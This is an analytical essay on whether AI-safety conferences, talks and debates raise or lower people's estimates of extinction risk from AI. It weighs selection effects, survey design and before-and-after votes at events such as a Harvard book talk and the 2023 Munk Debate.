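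The larger survey by Grace and colleagues did ask for probabilities. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median estimate for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question, and 5% among those who had thought little about it. On a related question about extremely bad outcomes, the paper's tables conflict. One puts 71% of the group that had thought more above 10%, but another gives that group's median as 5%, so the comparison of 9% with 5% is safer. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think more about the subject because they are already concerned. Even if thinking caused the whole difference, it would add four percentage points, far too little to produce the estimates of 80% or 96% that made Sempere uneasy.

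A single conversation seems able to change some researchers' minds. In early 2022 Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting arguments for concern and discussing their reactions. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences, so they were not selected for an interest in AI safety, though they did have to agree to talk. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that of the 86 people contacted five to six months later, 82 replied, and 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Those who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments.

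These interviews come closer than Field's readings to what Bensinger describes, because the researchers could raise objections and hear answers. But the 51% figure does not show how many people became more worried and how many found the case weaker than they expected. The interviews also had no control group, and people may have wanted to be kind to an interviewer who had spent an hour with them.

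Expertise in AI does not by itself make extinction a researcher's main worry. Only 3% of the researchers in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* were most worried about existential risk, which did not reach the top ten concerns. This finding is compatible with the estimates that Grace and her colleagues collected, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about harms she thinks are nearly certain. But it counts against the simple claim that people become alarmed as they learn how AI works.

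### The converts people hear about

A psychology professor told a conference of American conservatives in 2025 that, generally, the more people know about AI, the higher their p(doom). When he posted the talk on the EA Forum, a reader asked for evidence. The reader doubted that AI would be progressing if everyone who understood it thought it would kill them, and noted that the companies building it employ thousands of well-informed people.

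The reader also thought that publicity gives a misleading picture. When a prominent researcher becomes more worried, the movement draws attention to it and newspapers have a good headline. People who are hopeful about AI have less reason to publicize a researcher who became less worried, or who read the arguments and stayed unconvinced. Suppose 100 researchers study the case for high risk, and 15 become more worried, 15 become less worried and 70 do not change their minds. If the public hears about ten of the first group and one of the second, studying the case will seem to nearly always raise concern, even though it had no net effect.

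The professor then narrowed his claim to knowledge of AI risk and AI safety. He pointed out that billions of people know nothing about the subject and have a p(doom) of zero. He also argued that developers have strong incentives not to learn too much about the dangers, since they could lose their peace of mind, their careers or their shares in the company. The reader doubted that many developers had never met the arguments, which are fairly simple and decades old. People who start at zero can only raise their estimates, so a rise among them would not show that people who already know the basic arguments become more worried as they learn more.

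If conferences mainly correct ignorance, newcomers' estimates should move most, and those of people who have worked on AI safety for years should move little. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports results from one event that fit this pattern. The upward shift was smaller among people with more prior familiarity, and self-described experts' estimates did not rise. However, newcomers may also be the most eager to fit in, so social pressure could produce the same pattern.

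### The record on AI progress

Matthews gives a different reason to trust the community. Its members predicted AI's rise when most experts did not. In 2015, several people he met at EA Global were already open to the idea that AI would improve quickly and transform society. Some built careers around it, including Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and more or less founded the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks.

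The community's more recent forecasts also did well. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews says the actual figure is on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion. At the end of 2024 Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came from the same community, made forecasts for 2025 that Matthews calls very accurate. Their main error was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did. Even superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, underestimated some of AI's recent progress.

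Matthews is not a neutral judge, since he now works for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, and he chose which forecasters to mention. A proper test would score every forecast that community members made, including the wrong ones. But the community's record has also persuaded a commenter who had long doubted AI safety. The commenter had once considered a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic, but reluctantly admitted that the community had been right about AI's progress and, if anything, too cautious.

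The same commenter did not think this settled anything about risk, and doubted that the community's work had made AI safer. The community's being right about progress can still justify a higher p(doom), because AI has to become powerful before it can destroy humanity. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance of superhuman AI this century and a 10% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. His p(doom) is 2%. If the community's record leads him to raise the first estimate to 90%, his p(doom) rises to 9%, though he thinks superhuman AI is no more dangerous than before. To reach 50%, he would also have to believe that superhuman AI is more likely than not to cause a catastrophe, and forecasts of investment or revenue are not direct evidence for that.

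Gates found that the first of these steps, believing that very general AI will eventually arrive, was close to a prerequisite for concern, and that researchers who did not believe this hardly ever reported changing their minds during the interview. Much of the rise in estimates since 2022 could therefore be a reasonable response to AI's progress, among both conference attendees and others.

Trust earned on one question can easily spread to others. Another commenter argued that readers should also trust people who take the welfare of AI systems seriously, because that idea sounds as implausible today as transformative AI did in 2015. Matthews, more careful, says his error was not a failure to adopt the community's exact assessment of AI's dangers, and that the people he met in 2015 disagreed about those dangers then and still do. Since they all foresaw AI's importance, that success cannot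 show which of their estimates of doom is right.

The forecasters may also have helped to make their predictions come true. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), henryaj points out that early effective altruists helped invent the training method that turned language models into useful assistants. Others worked out early that larger models would improve predictably, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. This might all have happened anyway, as henryaj admits. But if the essay is right, part of the community's record reflects its members' influence over AI's development, and so is weaker evidence that they can foresee events they do not control. The record is also less convincing as proof of good judgement about danger, since some of the people who saw AI coming may have hastened that danger.

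## The view that gatherings mostly attract people who were already worried

A third view is that gatherings mostly do not change people's estimates of risk, whether by inflating or correcting them. On this view, attendees are more worried than outsiders because worried people are more likely to attend, and their average estimate would be just as high if they never talked to each other.

To attend an AI-safety event, a person has to hear of it, want to go, be admitted, and spend money and a weekend on it. Concern about AI makes each of these steps more likely.

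### From hearing of an event to attending it

Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 put the risk at 50% and the other 900 put it at 5%, for an average of 9.5%. Of the 100 worried people, 80 hear of a conference, 50 apply and the organisers admit 40. The other 900 read fewer of the blogs that mention such events, so only 180 hear of it. Of those, 36 apply and 18 get in. So 40% of the worried group attend, compared with 2% of the rest.

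| Stage | People at 50% | People at 5% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 9.5% |
| Hear of the conference | 80 | 180 | 19% |
| Apply | 50 | 36 | 31% |
| Attend | 40 | 18 | 36% |

The 58 attendees average about 36% and the 942 people who stay at home average about 8%, though nobody has changed their mind.

Most of the rise happens before the organisers review any applications. If they admitted everyone who applied, the average would still be 31%. We can therefore infer little about how typical EA Global's attendees are from its approval of 84% of applications. Events open to everyone can have the same problem. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at Harvard had a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began.

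People often reach the community by unusual routes. Among LessWrong readers who answered a 2023 survey, 29% had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction novel by Yudkowsky. Another 16% had followed a link from a blog popular with rationalists, and 11% had heard of the site from a friend. Only five people, about 1%, had come from a favourable news report. People who arrive through the novel need not already be worried about AI, but they may share a taste for long speculative arguments that could lead people both to the community and to worry about AI.

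### Returning, moving and leaving

Selection continues after a person's first event. In the same survey, about 40% of respondents had been to a LessWrong meetup, but only about a third of them went regularly. About 17% had spent time with the community in California, and about a third of those had stayed for years rather than days or months. An outsider who visits Berkeley mostly meets the people who stayed. If worried visitors are more likely to stay than unworried ones, the residents will be more worried than the visitors were, even if living there doesn't make anyone more worried.

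A community's average estimate can also rise year after year because sceptics leave. Suppose the organisers in the example invite all 58 attendees back and no newcomers. Thirty of the 40 people at 50% return, but only 6 of the 18 people at 5%, many of whom found the weekend tiresome. The average is now 42.5%, and if the same proportions return the year after, it will be about 46%. A journalist who asked everyone for their p(doom) each year would see the average climb from 36% to 46% and might report that the conference was frightening people, even though everyone still attending had kept their original estimate.

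Comparing a community's average estimates from different years is risky. About 65% of the LessWrong readers who answered in 2023 had not taken part in any of the site's earlier surveys, so a change in the average since then could easily reflect a change in who answered.

Departures can also lead people to change their estimates. If a newcomer defers to the group's average of 42.5%, which excludes everyone who thought the risk was low and left, selection has changed the newcomer's estimate, but the change will look like persuasion.

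Selection alone can't raise a group's average above the highest estimate that people already held, which is 50% in the example. This limit matters little in practice, because enough people outside the community already give high estimates to fill a conference many times over. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, about 47% of those who answered the main question on extinction gave a probability of at least 10%.

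### Estimates in different groups

If gatherings mostly attract people who were already worried, groups that people join because of AI risk should give higher estimates than groups they join for other reasons. Several surveys allow a rough comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports AI researchers' answers from 2023 and quotes results from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, reports answers from 44 people working on long-term AI risk, out of about 117 he tried to reach. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed a similar group at around the same time. In February 2026, people invited to a summit for leaders in the field answered questions before it began.

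| Group | Event they estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 88 | 0.38% | – |
| General existential-risk experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 15 | 4.75% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI-risk researchers, 2021 (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, no date | 75 | 10% | 23% |
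| AI-risk researchers, 2021 (Bensinger) | Future far worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 44 | 30% | 40% |
| AI-safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

The pattern fits selection, since the three groups that work on AI risk give the highest estimates, but they also answered different questions. The tournament allows a better comparison because everyone in it estimated the same event. Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave a median of 2%, AI experts 3% and general existential-risk experts 4.75%, all well above the superforecasters' 0.38%. Because there were only 15 general experts, their true median could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%, so the difference between them and the AI experts may be due to chance, though the difference between them and the superforecasters probably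 isn't.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. Grace and her colleagues randomly gave researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5% when they asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or severe disempowerment, and 10% when they asked about humans' inability to control advanced AI causing it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. When the tournament's organisers surveyed college graduates, estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

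#### Two surveys of almost the same people

The two surveys from 2021 show how much a group's answer depends on the details of the survey. Both went to people at several of the same organisations, yet the medians were 10% and 30%. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett got the lower median, even though they asked about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse, which might have been expected to produce the higher one.

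The answer format may be part of the explanation. Bensinger let people write any number, while the other survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger also worked at MIRI and was known to think the risk was high. He acknowledged that this might have influenced respondents, who could have given the answers they thought he wanted.

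MIRI's staff made up 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. On his question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, the five people's estimates had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%. However, when Bensinger excluded MIRI's staff and everyone who had not named an employer, the median was still 26%. The inclusion of MIRI's staff therefore explains only a little of the gap between the surveys.

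On the same question, OpenAI's respondents gave a mean of about 21% and MIRI's gave 80%. All of these people worked on long-term AI risk and had presumably met the main arguments, so unfamiliarity with them is unlikely to explain the gap. Someone who thinks disaster is likely has more reason to work at MIRI, and MIRI has more reason to hire them. Colleagues may also have influenced each other, or the two groups may have weighed the same arguments differently. A sample of five people is too small to support a firmer conclusion.

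Even people who work on this subject disagree widely. One of Bensinger's respondents answered that question with 2% and another with 96%. Bensinger had expected more agreement, predicting in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a permanent, drastic loss caused by unsolved technical safety problems. When he put a similar question to researchers in 2021, 11 of the 19 from those organisations (58%) gave a chance above 10%. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that his original claim might have been wrong. If an insider can misjudge his colleagues' views this badly, so can a newcomer who talks to a dozen people at a party.

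Selection also affects whose estimates become public. When Bensinger published his results, a reader compared them with about 15 earlier estimates, many of them public statements by people at the same organisations, and found his were among the highest. Another reader admitted to giving lower numbers in conversation with people who might find high ones off-putting, and to feeling uneasy about answering 65% in an anonymous survey where respected effective altruists might say 10%. If others feel the same, the published estimates understate how worried the community is. But embarrassment can't be the whole explanation, because earlier anonymous surveys also produced lower figures than Bensinger's.

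#### Who answers a survey of AI researchers

Survey respondents select themselves, just as conference attendees do. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and her colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true median estimate could be below 5%.

There are good reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents to attract people with no special interest in it. Only about 10% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little about the subject also had a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part because AI risk alarmed them. The mean of 16.2% deserves less confidence, because a fairly small number of enthusiasts with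 very high estimates could raise it without affecting the median.

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, twice that of researchers educated in Europe or North America. They were also somewhat less likely to take part, so the overall figures may slightly understate concern. Some of them may since have moved to California, but the social scene in Berkeley probably doesn't explain the difference, so people can evidently arrive at high estimates in other ways.

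Researchers' estimates also changed little over time. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed researchers in 2019, reported a median of 2%. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, even though researchers came to expect machines to outperform humans at every task 13 years sooner. The typical AI researcher therefore didn't become more pessimistic in the year after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon".

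In a different survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI and 5% named hype. They chose this approach because they think that asking for the probability of catastrophe hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for their other concerns.

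Their sample was also more prone to selection bias. They invited 99,516 authors, paid none of them, and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. (The paper's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.) AI Impacts, which has an interest in defending its own work, notes that this is much lower than its own response rate of 15%.

The comparison group matters too, because outsiders are sometimes more worried. In O'Donovan's survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate poll. Most of those people were probably not thinking of extinction, but whether attendees are more worried than outsiders can still depend on which danger and which outsiders are considered.

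#### Early surveys at conferences

At a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, attendees estimated the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their estimates were notably lower than those Bensinger collected in 2021. The attendees were surely a selected group, but many came because of pandemics, nuclear war or other dangers. An event that attracts people who worry about catastrophe does not necessarily attract people who worry about AI. The question was also narrower than Bensinger's, because it covered only extinction and set a deadline.

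*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) combined survey responses from several groups, including people from conferences in 2011 and 2012. The median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. In Grace's broader surveys of published AI researchers in 2016 and 2022, the equivalent date was about 2060. The gap is consistent with selection, because people who expect such machines soon have more reason to attend conferences about them. However, the surveys defined the machines differently, which may explain part of the gap.

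### Leaders at an invited summit

The leaders who answered in February 2026 were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Half of them put the risk between 14% and 50%, and nine put it at 70% or higher. The lowest estimate was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023, even though the leaders were estimating only the risk by 2100.

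Some respondents explained what they meant by their estimates, and their meanings differed widely. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Leaders who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.25 between the expected year and the estimated risk).

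The organisers warned that the respondents were a self-selected group. A critic in the comments thought the organisers had also invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas. He said the organisers had told them to read memos by some of the most central figures behind those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as agreement among leaders in AI safety. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

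The survey's author accepted that an event about existential risk would attract people who cared about it, but thought the critic was exaggerating the memos' influence. The organisers highlighted some memos at first but soon let attendees' votes decide which were prominent, and some of the organisers' original choices received fewer votes than other memos. Many attendees had thought about these questions long before, and the author believed, without complete data, that many had answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

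The critic's complaint was mainly about priorities. Several popular memos argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over. If the memos changed any answers, they probably changed these. Neither side suggested that the memos had raised anyone's overall probability of catastrophe, so selection better explains the median of 25%. Anyone with the date of each response could test the memos' influence by comparing early answers with late ones.

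Other commenters named groups they thought were missing. One noted that researchers who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect human-level AI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to come to such a summit. Another listed several groups whose views differ from the main circle's, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the groups on that list were decently represented. More academics would probably have lowered the average risk estimate, but more people from MIRI would have raised it, so selection can shift a gathering's average in either direction.

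### Changes within one person

Selection cannot explain a change in one person's estimate, such as a rise from 5% on Friday to 15% on Monday. It also can't explain why Yoshua Bengio changed his mind after ChatGPT's release, or why half the researchers Vael Gates contacted months after their interviews reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Such changes need another cause, such as an argument, a wish to fit in or news.

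Surveys that follow individuals can still have selection bias if some people don't answer the second time. Suppose 100 people attend a workshop, and 20 become more worried, 20 become less worried and 60 stay the same. If everyone who became more worried fills in the final survey but only half of each other group does, the matched answers will show twice as many people becoming more worried as less worried. Researchers can compare the starting estimates of those who answered twice with those who dropped out, but this won't show whether people dropped out because of how the workshop affected them.

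An estimate can also drift on its own. Many of Bensinger's respondents described their numbers as uncertain or unstable. Someone's estimate might vary between 5% and 25%, depending on their mood and what they have just read. If they tend to apply for conferences when it is near 25%, it will probably be lower a month later, whatever happens at the conference. The timing of their application would then make the event look reassuring. Other people apply because their worry is already growing, which could make the event look alarming. Comparing attendees with people who applied at the same time but did not attend would help with both problems.

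Even a well-measured effect on attendees may not apply to anyone else. People who choose to spend a weekend discussing AI risk may be unusually open to the arguments, unusually eager to belong, or so familiar with the subject that little would change their minds. If a conference raises the estimates of people who chose to attend from 10% to 15%, it might affect a researcher sent by his employer much more, or not at all.

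## Whether one evening's talk or debate changes estimates

The most direct way to learn whether an event changes people's estimates is to ask them the same question just before and just after it. Organisers did this at two well-documented events about existential risk from AI. Attendees at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026 gave higher estimates afterwards. At a debate in Toronto in June 2023 between two worried scientists and two sceptical ones, the audience moved slightly towards the sceptics.

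### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. For about 13 minutes he summarised the case that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety. For instance, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because learning from human data may help them understand human values better.

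Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Attendees answered anonymously, using a QR code or a link. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares took this wording from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, but had attendees choose one of seven ranges (under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%) instead of writing a number. They also asked attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference.

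That assumption probably makes people's answers higher than their p(doom), and the rise in their answers larger than the rise in their p(doom). If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will step in and remove the danger, a move from 50% to 56% on the Harvard question raises their p(doom) only from 25% to 28%.

Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people, about half the audience. Around half of these 89 worked outside academia, 13 were retired, and only four were undergraduates.

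Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because if each of the 35 people who changed had been equally likely to move up or down, 29 or more would have moved up in only about one in 17,000 such events.

The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but a few people changing their answers can move it by 20 points even when most of the audience keep theirs, as they did at Harvard. This is because the median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and here it was almost certain to be one of seven values.

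The means are also less precise than their decimal places imply. Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so anyone who chose 40–60% counted as 50%. This method would record a move from 39% to 41% as a rise of 20 points and a move from 41% to 59% as no change.

Even if the six-point rise is accurate, it is small compared with the gap that existed before the talk, when the attendees' mean estimate was already 34 points above that of the AI researchers in 2023. The added assumption, the answer ranges and two years of progress in AI may explain part of that gap, but people who come to hear about a book with that title are also likely to be worried already. Their answers to another question also suggest that they were. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023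 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the talk, 96% of the attendees agreed.

#### Newcomers and self-described experts

In the second survey, attendees also said how much they had heard or read about the arguments before that day. People who had heard less were more likely to raise their estimates.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
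|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining person had heard nothing at all about the subject, and also moved up.

Too few self-described experts changed their answers to support a conclusion. There were only two, and two coin tosses both come up tails a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate objections such as the one about language models. That is possible, but the attendees rated their own expertise, and nobody tested it.

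The contrast between the other groups is stronger evidence, and it fits argument exposure, because people who had already read a great deal about AI risk had probably met most of what Soares could say in an hour. People who knew little started with much the same estimates as people who knew a lot, and tended to finish with higher ones. After the event, the correlation between familiarity and estimated risk was −0.25. This does not fit the idea that newcomers were simply catching up with better-informed people, since they should then have started with lower estimates and finished level.

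This might be because people change their estimates when they first hear the argument, then move partway back once they have read the replies to it. Or the more familiar attendees may have settled on their estimates long ago, and a short talk may have given them no reason to reconsider. The way Kestin and Soares measured familiarity could also exaggerate the pattern. They asked about it only after the event, when people surprised by the talk might have remembered knowing less beforehand than they actually had.

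Attendees also became surer of their answers. Their mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. Mean confidence rose most, by 0.8 points, among people who had known only a little about the subject. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, though the correlation was modest (0.29).

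Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people really had revised their beliefs. It does make it less likely that attendees left confused and picked a higher number at random. But a fluent speaker arguing one side can make people more confident whether or not the argument is sound. An hour is also very little time to become much more confident about the future of a technology, particularly for people who had barely considered it before.

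### Other explanations for the rise

The same 89 people gave higher answers an hour later, so selection cannot explain the increase. News is also an unlikely cause, because few of them would have learned anything about AI during that hour except from the event.

Even so, a control group would have helped, especially one that heard a different speaker. Half the audience could have gone to another room to hear a sceptical author. If their estimates had fallen by six points, people at such events might tend to move towards the speaker's view, whoever is speaking. If their estimates had risen too, thinking about human extinction might be enough to raise them, whatever the speaker argues. The Harvard study cannot distinguish these explanations from the one its authors favour, that Soares had good arguments which many attendees had not heard.

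Attendees may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, which is called a demand effect. They had just heard an author argue that AI could kill everyone when they saw the same question about extinction again, so they could easily guess which answer he hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher estimates, and that anonymity reduces this pressure without removing it. An anonymous survey protects people from their neighbours' disapproval, but they may still want to be polite to a guest or to feel that they spent the evening well.

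Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. Because he was measuring his own persuasiveness, an independent replication would be more useful than usual. His roles give no particular reason to doubt the counts, though, and the paper discusses its limitations at some length.

Forty attendees answered only the first survey, perhaps because they left early, were unpersuaded and uninterested in answering again, or were in a hurry to get home. The 89 people who answered both surveys raised their estimates by 6.4 points on average, or about 570 points in total. If the other 40 did not change their estimates at all, the mean rise among all 129 people who answered the first survey was 570 divided by 129, or about 4.4 points. For the mean rise to be zero, the 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points each on average, which seems unlikely after a talk of this kind.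 The missing answers therefore make the size of the effect doubtful, but probably not its direction. Another 24 people answered only the second survey, so their earlier estimates are unknown.

Nobody asked the attendees for their estimates again a week or a month later, so the study shows only what they were willing to report as the event ended. They may have returned to their old estimates soon afterward.

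### The Munk Debate in Toronto

On 22 June 2023, a sold-out audience at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall heard a debate on the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for the resolution. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it.

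Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. The four then talked for about 40 minutes before making closing statements. Bengio and Tegmark's opening statements together lasted about 12 minutes, almost as long as Soares's talk at Harvard, and the open discussion was only slightly longer than his conversation with Kestin. In Toronto, however, two prominent scientists argued the other side.

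Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. LeCun agreed that superintelligent AI was possible but thought people would keep it under control because nobody would be foolish enough to build a dangerous version. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human ability for a long time and called her opponents' fears ungrounded speculation. Bengio told the audience that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind.

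According to Karl von Wendt's essay *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution before the debate and 33% disagreed. When the organisers asked, 92% said they might change their minds depending on how the debate went, which the moderator called extraordinary and possibly a record for the series. Von Wendt thinks the risk is serious and had expected his side to win easily.

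The closing vote failed, apparently because the voting system in the hall broke down, so the organisers asked people to vote by email afterwards. The video of the debate showed 61% in favour of the resolution, but the organisers later published a final tally of 64% in favour and 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing and a win for the sceptics. At the time, the organisers reported a 4-point gain for the sceptics, and rounding could explain the difference.

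A swing this small could appear even if nobody had changed their mind, because one side may have been more likely to reply to the email. Suppose 670 people in the hall were for the resolution and 330 against, and that 50% of the supporters replied and 57% of the opponents. That gives 335 votes for and 188 against, so support appears to have fallen from 67% to 64%. The number of people who replied is unknown. Von Wendt counted the raised hands of the people shown on camera behind the stage and found almost a tie, so the real swing may equally have been larger than the official one.

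Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The vote does not show this, because the organisers reported totals rather than each person's two answers. The swing would have been 3 points if 3% of the audience had moved to the sceptics and everyone else had stayed put, but also if 20% had moved to the sceptics and 17% had moved the other way. In the second case, 37% of the audience would have changed their minds, and it would be much easier to believe the 92% who said they were open to persuasion.

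At least one viewer, a commenter under von Wendt's essay, moved against the general swing. The commenter thought the sceptics had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, mostly because the sceptics "only made points I already knew and agreed with". This is one person's recollection, though it fits the Harvard finding that people move less when the arguments are familiar. It also shows that who won a debate is a poor guide to what its listeners learned.

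People in the Toronto vote could only agree or disagree with the resolution, so the vote could miss almost any change in belief that did not cross a person's own threshold for calling something a threat. Someone whose p(doom) fell from 50% to 15% might well agree both times, since a 15% chance of catastrophe is still a threat. Someone else might move from 4% to 6% and change their vote. The Harvard question would have recorded the first change, along with any other change larger than one range.

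Von Wendt offered several explanations for the swing, which he called highly speculative. LeCun may have looked like the moderate on stage, because he accepted that superintelligent AI was possible while Mitchell dismissed the whole worry. The sceptics could also rely on familiar rules of thumb, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology, while the arguments for danger take longer to explain. If the second explanation is right, a short debate favours the side with the more familiar case, and the result is weak evidence of which side is correct. But other readers thought that Tegmark had argued badly, or that Mitchell's confidence had made her persuasive, and either could have produced the same vote.

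### Other audience votes on AI

An earlier debate moved its audience sharply the other way. On 9 March 2016, the debate series Intelligence Squared U.S. (now Open to Debate) hosted a debate in New York on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". According to Open to Debate's transcript, support for the motion rose from 30% to 59%, and opposition fell from 41% to 30%. The undecided share, initially 29%, must have fallen to 11%.

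The motion was about trust, so a listener could have changed sides over jobs without thinking about existential risk. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who argued for distrust, said he accepted the engineering but objected to the stories people tell about it. He thought that calling a translation program intelligent conceals the millions of human translators whose work it copies, and could put people out of work for no good reason. One of his opponents, Martine Rothblatt, asked the audience to trust that people would build artificial minds with care.

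The motion's wording may also have inflated the swing. It contained a negative, and the moderator warned the audience to be careful. An attendee writing for IEET, an institute run by one of the losing debaters, recalled that the negative confused people, and thought some who distrusted AI had pressed the wrong key in the first vote and the right one in the second. The attendee also said swings in the series were usually smaller. Confusion probably doesn't explain the whole swing, though, because some people did change their minds. The journalist Louise Matsakis, who covered the evening in VICE's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* (2016), had thought she knew enough to vote in favour of AI, but changed her vote by the end.

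Small movements are common too. The University of Luxembourg's *AI Café 2023* (2023) records that support rose from 85% to 88% in a public debate on AI in medicine. In another debate, support was 96% at both votes, which left little room for an increase. Neither debate was about extinction.

In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, the director of the Soho Forum, another debate series, says he counts only people who vote both before and after a debate, and treats any margin below 5 percentage points as a dead heat. One reason is that people can cheat by voting first for the side they oppose and then switching to the side they support. Before one debate, the side arguing against the resolution published a post proposing this tactic, although Epstein had no evidence that it affected the result. Fourteen of the forum's first 60 debates ended with margins below 5 points. His rule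 does not apply exactly to the Toronto debate, whose figures include no undecided voters, but a small swing among an unknown number of people replying by email deserves at least as much doubt.

Even a well-run vote can be hard to interpret if the resolution contains two claims. In November 2023, the Soho Forum debated a resolution that AI threatens humanity's survival and that governments must act (The Soho Forum, 2023). A libertarian who left convinced that AI threatens humanity's survival might still vote against the resolution because he thinks governments would make the danger worse.

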